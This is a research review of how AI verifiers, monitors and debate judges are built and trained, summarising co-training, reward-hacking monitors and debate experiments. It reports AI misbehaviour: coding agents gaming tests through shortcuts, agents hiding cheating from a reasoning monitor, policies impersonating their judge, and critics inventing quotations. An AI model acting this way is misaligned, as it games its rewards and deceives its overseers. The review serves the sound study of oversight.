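Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, without outside labels. A single model, Qwen3-4B-Base, acts as both generator and verifier, and trains on 14,000 mathematics problems without seeing the answers. It tries each problem many times and takes the most common answer as a provisional label.

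The next step depends on what share of the attempts agree. If at least 60% do, the model treats the most common answer as correct and also uses it to train its verification. If between 40% and 60% do, it uses the most common answer without checking it. If fewer than 40% do, it checks each of the five most common answers eight times. It then uses the most common answer that passes more than half of its checks as the label, or skips the problem if none does. The model therefore learns to verify on easy problems and uses that ability to choose labels for hard ones. Training penalizes the verifier more for accepting a wrong answer than for rejecting a correct one.

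When the researchers stopped updating the verifier, its error rate rose above 0.35 as the generator improved, but with updates it fell to almost zero. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, the model trained with an updated verifier was right 18.2% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 9.8% for the model trained with a frozen verifier. The chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts was 47.0%, compared with 28.8%. Training with the frozen verifier gave worse results on all five benchmarks the researchers compared.

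The contest scores are the firmer evidence because they come from an answer key. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so 8.4 percentage points equals two or three problems, but the results point in the same direction across benchmarks, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A frozen verifier also helped little here. A run with no verifier scored 8.5% on single attempts, and it also lacked a bonus for varied answers that the other two runs had.

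Majority voting can partly make up for a loop's lack of outside information, because a vote over dozens of attempts is more reliable than one attempt as long as wrong answers are scattered and right ones coincide. With majority voting alone, though, the model became confident in shared wrong answers, and the accuracy of its rewards dropped to about 0.4. With the updated verifier, reward accuracy stayed at about 0.8, but around 30% of the provisional labels were still wrong at the end of training.

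Training on known answers still worked better than training on the model's own labels. Averaged over six benchmarks, the same 4-billion-parameter model got 45.6% of single attempts right after training on known answers and 42.5% after training on its own labels. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 50.6% and 44.4%. After an extra phase of training aimed only at single-attempt accuracy, the smaller model trained on its own labels overtook the version trained on known answers on three benchmarks, but it had also received more training.

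### Making the evaluator's job too easy

Accurate outside labels don't guarantee that co-training will go well. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs. Tests determined which programs were correct, so the labels did not depend on the model. The model received one reward for writing programs that passed the tests and another for scoring both programs in a pair accurately, with scores close to 1 for correct programs and close to 0 for incorrect ones.

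The researchers describe two ways joint training can collapse. In the first, the verifier gives every program a middling score so that it is never very wrong. They prevented this by giving no reward for a score more than 0.2 from the truth. The second involves both writing and verifying. If both programs in a pair can be wrong, the model may start writing empty or obviously wrong programs, which are easy to score correctly. Suppose that on a hard problem it writes a correct program 5% of the time and receives an average reward of 0.5 for verifying. If the two rewards count equally, its average total is 0.55. Blank programs receive no reward for writing but allow a reward of nearly 1 for verifying, so the model gets a higher total by not attempting the problem.

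A separate generator would have no reason to write blank programs, because they never pass the tests. The collapse can occur because one network receives the rewards for both generating and verifying. Singh and colleagues solved the problem by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program, so a batch with no correct programs earns no reward. They describe the collapse only qualitatively, but it shows a weakness in measuring evaluators on the current generator's outputs. The verifier in this loop would be almost perfectly accurate on those outputs when checked against the labels, because the generator had stopped producing anything hard to judge.

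With the fix in place, co-training helped. Singh and colleagues gave every method eight samples per problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning used all eight to write programs, while co-training used four to write and four to verify. The co-trained model still wrote more correct programs on three benchmarks, by 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points. A verifier trained on fresh programs also chose better solutions on every benchmark than one trained on programs the model had written before training began. Both sets of programs were labelled using tests, so this difference came from how recent the programs were.

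### Can any fixed reward stay effective?

Qwen, Alibaba's language model team, makes the most general case for co-training in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The team claims that no fixed reward function stays effective as a policy grows more capable, at least for coding agents (models that carry out programming tasks over many steps). People rarely say everything they want from software, and often discover what they left out only when they see a result they dislike. Every test or judge therefore only approximates their intent. Training widens the gap, because the policy learns to satisfy the approximation where it differs from the intent. The team concludes that verification must keep changing with the generator.

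It judges a reward by three criteria. Scalability means that developers can produce the reward cheaply in the quantities that training needs. Faithfulness is how much of the user's intent the reward reflects. Robustness is whether it stays faithful on unusual inputs and under pressure from a stronger generator. The team thinks most existing rewards meet only two of these. Automated tests are scalable and fairly robust, but check only a small part of what users want. Language-model judges are scalable and capture more of the intent, but a strong policy can exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust but far too slow. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 verifiers for robots in *No Free Checker* and found a similar trade-off. High scores were generally less informative when they were cheaper and more readily available.

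The claim about fixed rewards is too broad, because a program that checks Sudoku never needs an update, however good the solver becomes. The team also cites Rice's theorem, but that only rules out a perfect checker for all programs. The argument is more convincing for tasks whose requirements nobody has fully written down, which include most software.

In the team's main experiment, an agent repaired bugs in real software and was rewarded if the repaired program passed its tests. The tests check only the final program, so an agent can pass by finding an existing fix instead of working one out. One version of the model did this in 4.3% of its attempts. Those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts, so reinforcement learning would encourage this shortcut. Several other shortcuts were more common but passed less often than average, so reinforcement learning would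 encourage them less.

To discourage shortcuts, the team added a monitor that checks the record of each attempt, including the commands the agent ran and the files it opened, against a list of suspicious patterns. The monitor lowers the reward when it finds a match. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer examines recent attempts, mainly those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and adds any new recurring shortcut to the list. This is co-training, but it updates a list instead of retraining a network. The added information comes from the record of how the agent worked, which the tests don't check.

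The table gives average results on three benchmarks of software repair. The last row adds the two above it.

| Share of attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests without triggering it | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The team calls the first group hacked and the second clean. The monitor nearly eliminated hacked solutions and raised the number of clean ones by half. The unmonitored model passed the tests more often, so someone who looked only at the tests would have picked the wrong model. Its pass rate stayed high during training, while its number of clean solutions fell sharply towards the end.

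The Qwen team made these measurements itself, and it counted hacks with the same monitor that had penalised the model during training. A model can lower that count by giving up shortcuts or by finding ones that aren't on the list, and a solution that passes the tests using an unlisted shortcut counts as clean. The monitor may also flag some harmless behaviour, which would make the unmonitored model look worse than it was. The 20-point improvement in clean solutions is large enough that much of it is probably real. But the experiment compares a monitored run with an unmonitored one, so it doesn't separate the benefit of updating the list from the benefit of having a monitor.

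The team's other rewards draw on different sources of information. For web pages, a judge that read code and screenshots encouraged the model to write longer and longer code. A judge that clicked through the page in a browser avoided this and led to better test scores. After the team trained a model on pages this judge had picked as the best of four, the model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. This is better evidence than the monitor's own count because people did not supply the training signal.

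Users' reactions are another source of outside labels. One team collected 125,528 sessions of its company's engineers working with a coding assistant, and had a language model classify each reply as approval, disapproval or neither. Excluding opening requests, about 77% of replies were neutral, 20% negative and 3.5% positive. Training on these reactions raised the share of tasks solved on an internal benchmark to 28.1%, from 14.8% with training that ignored whether users had approved. The team chose not to distil the reactions into a reward model because it believed a policy would learn to exploit one.

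An update can also make an evaluator worse. The team wrote successive sets of instructions for an AI evaluator of agents that build whole programs from a description, and compared its choices with the original programs' tests. With early versions, the evaluator sometimes passed code without running it, fixed the agent's bugs before grading, or explained away failed tests. Over four versions, the share of tasks on which it picked the best candidate rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. The share fell to 59.6% with a fifth version, which had still more detailed rules. The team could detect this decline only because it had the original tests.

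### Evaluators that take no part in training

Co-training can also leave the generator exploiting mistakes without the evaluator noticing any more. Wang and colleagues warn that it may stabilise the blind spots the two share instead of removing them. They cite work by Baker and colleagues on coding agents as an example of a policy adapting to its monitor. A monitor that read the agents' written reasoning caught a lot of cheating at first. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, some agents kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning, so the monitor could detect less cheating even if the agents cheated as often as before.

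Neither of the two measures inside the loop can rule this out. Moya and colleagues proved that, for a fixed verifier, a training record containing only scores looks the same whether the accepted answers are right or hacks. A developer therefore needs an evaluator that has never influenced the generator, such as the panel of three models that exposed the decline in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment. The generator cannot adapt to such a panel's particular mistakes, so outputs that exploit only the training evaluator should score worse with the panel.

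Suppose the panel passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If it passes a share s of the answers that the training evaluator has accepted, we can estimate the share that are wrong as

(0.95 − s) / (0.95 − 0.30)

A pass rate of 82% then means 20% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the pass rate later falls to 69%, the share of wrong answers has doubled to 40%, even if the training evaluator still accepts everything.

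This estimate assumes that the panel catches wrong answers equally well as the generator changes. If the panel passes 80% of the new hacks and 40% of answers are wrong, its pass rate would be 89%, and the formula would give an error rate of only 9%. Growing disagreement between the panel and the training evaluator is therefore a strong warning, but continued agreement is weaker evidence that nothing has gone wrong. It is weaker still if the panel's models come from the same developer or use the same evidence, since language models share many mistakes.

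A panel also loses its independence if developers use it to decide when to stop training or which version of the generator to release. Each decision selects for outputs that the panel rates highly. Choosing among ten versions applies far less pressure than thousands of training steps, but the effect builds up if developers use the same panel to choose for every new model. They can use one panel for these decisions and keep another for a final check.

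Wan and colleagues found that researchers validate a robot's verifier in three ways: by comparing it with human labels, by measuring the performance of the policy it trains, and by searching for inputs that it scores wrongly. Only the third is a deliberate search for mistakes. Researchers could run such a search by training a separate generator against a copy of the evaluator and having people examine its outputs. The Qwen team could also ask people to audit a random sample of the solutions that its monitor passed as clean.

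## What gives an evaluator an advantage over an equally capable generator?

Suppose a developer runs two copies of one model, one to write and one to judge. The two have the same knowledge, so any advantage the judge has must come from the conditions it works under. It can focus on finding faults, run the writer's program, require a proof, or consider objections from a third copy. But the writer can often use the same resources. If it tests its programs before submitting them, nearly all of them will pass those tests, and running the tests again will reveal little. A resource stays useful to the judge only if it still reveals mistakes after the writer has adapted to it.

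### More context and more computation

OpenAI's Codex uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes how the team built the reviewer. Most earlier reviewers were given little more than the changed lines, and a reviewer that has only a changed line can't detect when it breaks a function elsewhere that depends on it. When the team let GPT-5 read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review helped further.

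To measure how few tokens a reviewer needs, the team collected bugs that people had confirmed and varied the reviewer's token limit. The reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs with a small fraction of the tokens the generator had used. Raising the limit mostly reduced false alarms.

This test favours the reviewer because the bugs came from comments by an earlier version of OpenAI's review model, so a similar model could find them. Nobody knows how many other bugs the code contained. As the budget shrank, the share of known bugs found fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. This may be because the reviewer overlooks the same things as the generator, or because bugs in model-written code are harder to find.

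In everyday use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. The team concludes that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. These figures show how often people acted on its comments, but not how many bugs it missed.

It can be hard to tell even whether a comment is right. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) says that experienced engineers hired to grade the comments struggled with this. She had more than once dismissed a comment on her own code, then found after an hour's work that it was correct. She also warns that the generator might avoid its reviewer's objections by default, since both are the same model.

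The team uses different evaluators for training and for deployed review. A deployed comment is worth showing if this quantity is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If checking a comment takes 10 minutes, a correct comment saves an hour, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes, the reviewer should comment only when it is at least 37.5% confident. It will therefore leave many real bugs unreported. In training, false alarms don't waste a developer's time, so the team prefers a reward model that catches as many mistakes as possible.

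### Several checks instead of one

A developer can also use the extra computation for repeated checks. If three independent checks each miss 20% of errors, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of errors get past all three. The benefit shrinks quickly if the checks miss the same errors.

| Overlap between the three checks | Errors that all three miss |
|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 0.8% |
| Half of each check's misses are errors that no check can find | 10.1% |
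| All three miss exactly the same errors | 20% |

In the middle case, even a hundred checks would miss 10% of errors. Language models share many mistakes, so this case is more realistic than the first. Training makes the overlap matter more, because a policy trained against all three checks will move towards errors that none of them can find.

The table's figures apply when one objection is enough to reject an output. A majority vote can do worse than a single check. If each check finds a subtle flaw only 20% of the time, at least one of three independent checks will find it 49% of the time, but two or more will find it only 10% of the time.

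*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) tests a rule that rejects a proof if any check finds an error. In the experiments, majority voting made almost no difference, while this rule kept performing better as more checks were added. The best version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds an error. Looking closely at one part changes the task, so the later checks may catch errors that another full reading would miss.

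They tested this version on 1,000 human-graded olympiad solutions, counting anything short of full marks as wrong. A single reading by GPT-5 mini rejected about 66% of the wrong solutions (calculated from their reported scores), while the pessimistic method rejected 82%. The pessimistic method also accepted fewer of the correct solutions, 85% compared with 92%.

False rejections accumulate under this rule. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of sound proofs, three independent checks reject 14% of them and 64 reject 96%. That is a good reason to confirm each reported fault, as *DeepSeekMath-V2* did when labelling proofs automatically.

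Huang and colleagues also read samples of the rejections that the benchmark counted as mistakes. For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 8 of 10 pointed to a critical error the human graders had missed. For GPT-5, 9 of 20 did, and another 9 pointed to minor errors. But 18 of 20 rejections by the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B were nonsense. Rejecting on a single objection therefore suits judges whose objections are usually sound.

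The method also improved Gemini 3 Pro Preview's score on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model scored 13 of 42 points by itself, 17 when it revised its proofs after repeated checks of the whole proof, and 22 with the method, which divides proofs into parts. The method also used about a quarter fewer tokens than the repeated checks. But a five-point difference on six problems is weak evidence, because the score on one problem can account for most of it.

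When judges differ in quality, it makes sense to give the better ones more weight. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* does this with a method called Weaver, whose combination of 33 judges and reward models came close to a perfect verifier in the earlier comparison. On the same questions, a plain average of ten highly ranked reward models chose the right answer only 69.1% of the time, barely better than taking the generator's first answer.

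Weaver estimates how accurate each verifier is mostly from how often the verifiers agree, using very few labelled answers. In a simple case, each verifier is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and their errors are independent. If two verifiers have accuracies a and b, then

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

Suppose verifiers A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 58%, and B and C 56%. If all three are better than chance, only accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60% fit these rates. If right and wrong answers are equally common, an answer that A accepts and B and C reject is more likely right than wrong, because A's verdict is stronger evidence than the other two combined.

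Shared mistakes make this estimate too optimistic. If A and B make enough of the same mistakes to agree 84% of the time, the calculation gives A an accuracy of 98%, although A is still right only 90% of the time. Weaver assumes that verifiers err independently once we know whether an answer is right. Its developers found that each added verifier helped less, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

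Weaver also worked when no verifier was larger than the generator. With answers from Llama 3.1 8B and verifiers of at most 8 billion parameters, it reached 70.0% accuracy, compared with 57.2% for choosing the most common answer. This suggests that a varied group of verifiers can improve the answers of a generator of similar ability. However, these experiments used the combined score only to select among existing answers, not to train a policy.

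### Running the program

To judge a program from its source code, a model has to work out what the program would do. Running the program shows what it does on the inputs tried. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) run code to check it for security holes.

In FALCON, a language model writes scripts that attack a program with hostile inputs. The scripts do not specify what the program should do. FALCON runs them in an isolated environment and records what happens, including any commands the program executes. It then uses fixed rules to search the record for crashes and 21 signs of known weaknesses. A language model judges only the records that the rules leave undecided.

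The attacking model can also produce misleading evidence, such as a script that prints a secret itself and then reports that the program leaked it. FALCON checks whether the program under test caused the reported behaviour, and these checks discarded about 11% of the scripts in one set of experiments.

Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini write programs and revise them over five rounds, using one of four kinds of feedback. Hidden tests measured whether each program worked and was secure. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

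| Source of feedback | Programs the feedback called secure | Programs that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| Program that scans source code for known weaknesses | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Language model that reads the source code | +16.0 | 0 |
| Model-written tests with expected outputs | +11.8 | −1.7 |

The judge that read the source code approved more programs after each round of revision, but the programs did no better on the hidden tests. A few rounds were enough to produce overoptimisation, even though nobody trained the generator against the judge.

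A separate test compared judging code with judging behaviour. GPT-5.2 flagged 72% of insecure cases but also 50% of secure ones when it read the source code. It flagged nearly all the insecure cases and 24% of the secure ones when it read records of what the program did. But the benchmark supplied inputs that would expose a weakness, so this result does not show how often an attacker would find such inputs.

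Le and colleagues then trained two small coding models by reinforcement learning. Half of each reward came from tests of whether the program worked, and the other half from one of the security signals below. The table gives the share of programs that passed the hidden tests.

| Security reward | 3-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Source-code scanner | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Learned reward model | 29.5% | 54.5% |
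| Scanner and reward model | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and scanner | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and reward model | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Combining the scanner with the reward model did not beat the scanner alone, but adding FALCON improved both. This suggests that a new kind of evidence helps more than another evaluation of the same source code. With the smaller model, the scanner's and reward model's scores kept rising while performance on the hidden tests fell.

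Running a program reveals a security hole only if a script triggers it. During this training, FALCON counted a program as secure unless a fixed rule detected a violation, so the policy wasn't penalized for undiscovered holes. FALCON also reused scripts prepared in advance, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that a policy might learn to withstand only those. FALCON helped less on tasks in real software repositories, where the share of GPT-5.4's changes that met the security requirements rose from 20.3% to 25.3%.

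### Proving the program correct

A formal proof can cover every input, including those nobody thought to try. It needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. A program verifier then checks whether the code always satisfies it.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give the example of a program that finds a number in a list. Positions start at 0, and the program returns the list's length if the number isn't there. The specification has three clauses:

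1. The answer lies between 0 and the list's length.
2. If the answer is less than the length, the number is at that position.
3. The number is not at any earlier position.

Suppose the designer forgets the third clause. A program that always returns the list's length satisfies the other two, so the verifier would certify it even though the program never finds anything. The proof would be valid, but the statement it proved would leave out part of what the designer wanted.

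A policy can exploit this gap by changing the specification, or by telling the verifier to assume what it was supposed to prove. Ma and colleagues therefore compare the submitted specification with the original and reject unauthorised assumptions. Their reward gives partial credit for the share of required facts that a program proves. If a submission uses neither exploit, a partial proof scores between 0 and 1 and a complete proof scores between 2 and 3. A submission that changes the specification scores at most 0, and one that assumes its conclusion scores at most −2.

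With this reward, a 35-billion-parameter model learned to write verified programs for 93.5% of test problems, up from 66.1%. Training that rewarded only complete proofs reached 71.0%. If every attempt at a hard problem fails, a pass-or-fail reward gives the model nothing to learn from. These figures come from the checkpoints that did best on the test problems, so they are probably somewhat too high.

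Another experiment shows that a valid proof does not guarantee a working product. The model had to fix real software bugs and, for each one, write a separate verified program that captured the required behaviour. Before this training, 76.1% of attempts included a fully verified program, but only 59.6% of the fixes passed the project's hidden tests, so at least 16.5% of attempts combined a verified program with a failed fix. After training, the figures rose to 88.1% and 72.5%. The verifier never checked the fix itself, and the proof's relevance depended on how well its specification captured the required behaviour.

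Formal checking also takes a lot of work. The specifications for these software tasks had a median length of 117 lines, compared with 16 for the simpler programming problems. In mathematics, Huang and colleagues cite a system that needed hundreds of model calls and millions of tokens on average to produce a formally checked proof of one undergraduate contest problem. A proof checker such as Lean checks the formal proof extremely reliably, but someone still has to make sure that the formal theorem matches the intended one.

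### Debate in theory

When nobody can check an answer by running it or proving it formally, a judge may still benefit from hearing the case against it. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two models to argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. They showed that the judge could in principle settle questions far too hard for it to check alone.

Suppose one debater claims that White can force a win within 40 turns of a chess-like game, and another disagrees. If each turn offers 30 legal moves, there are about 10⁵⁹ possible games. The debaters settle the dispute by playing one game, and the judge only has to look at the final position. If both play perfectly, White wins exactly when the first debater is right.

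In complexity theory, a judge with limited time can use a single adviser's proof to settle questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. With two debaters who play optimally, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE includes all of NP and probably much more.

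The result assumes that the debaters always find the best move, which may take more computation than any real model has. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater can exploit this by breaking its argument into many smaller claims. Exactly one claim is false, but neither side can feasibly work out which. The opponent has to choose one claim to dispute. With 1,000 claims, a random choice finds the false one only 0.1% of the time, so the dishonest debater almost always wins, even if its opponent knows the argument contains an error.

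In prover-estimator debate, the opponent estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to find the false one. If it gives each of 1,000 independent claims a 99.9% chance, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%, too low to support the conclusion. The dishonest debater can't identify the false claim either, so it can't show that any particular estimate is badly wrong.

An honest debater's long argument could face the same doubts. The method therefore works best for arguments whose conclusions still hold despite a little uncertainty about each step, rather than for long chains in which every step must be correct.

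### Debate with weaker judges

Experiments can test whether real debaters and judges come close enough to this ideal. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before reading a debate and again afterward. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

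Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from one adviser who argued for a single answer did not help. The gain is clear, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two statements. Results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance.

Weighted voting among human judges raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining model judges produced a significant gain. When similar models discussed a debate, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. The opposite was true in panels of different models, which is another reason not to build a panel from copies of one model.

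Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when a critic helps a weaker judge. One model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. The table compares the judge's performance with the critic to its performance when it heard only the proposer's defence. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong answers.

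| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. The judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, with little change in how often it rejected right ones. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's objections instead of checking them. With only five pairings, we can't tell whether the critic's advantage or the judge's checking mattered more. A single critique worked as well as several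 rounds of argument.

Some judges may do better if the advisers cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers work through their disagreement step by step. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, this method beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges, but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse than debate for stronger ones. The method can't help when both advisers make the same mistake, because they have no disagreement to resolve.

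None of these experiments trained the debaters to win, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using contest-style mathematics problems. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve the problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the debate version, they also trained the same model as a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution. They measured true accuracy with an answer key that neither version used in training.

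Without a critic, the policy learned to manipulate the judge. It added comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did this in almost every solution. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The reward kept rising while true accuracy fell.

Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer, although the judge itself never changed. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the answer key supplied the reward. The gain from the critic was modest, but accuracy did not collapse after the peak, which matters more because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

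Critics can manipulate a judge too. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a subtle mistake. They think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), the policy's accuracy rose while its critic learned to win with spurious objections.

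When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. With this weaker judge, letting the policy reply to the critic brought accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger one.

In a last experiment, the critic was trained using the answer key. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately when that was its only task, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A critic as capable as the generator may therefore find a mistake but fail to convince a weaker judge of it.
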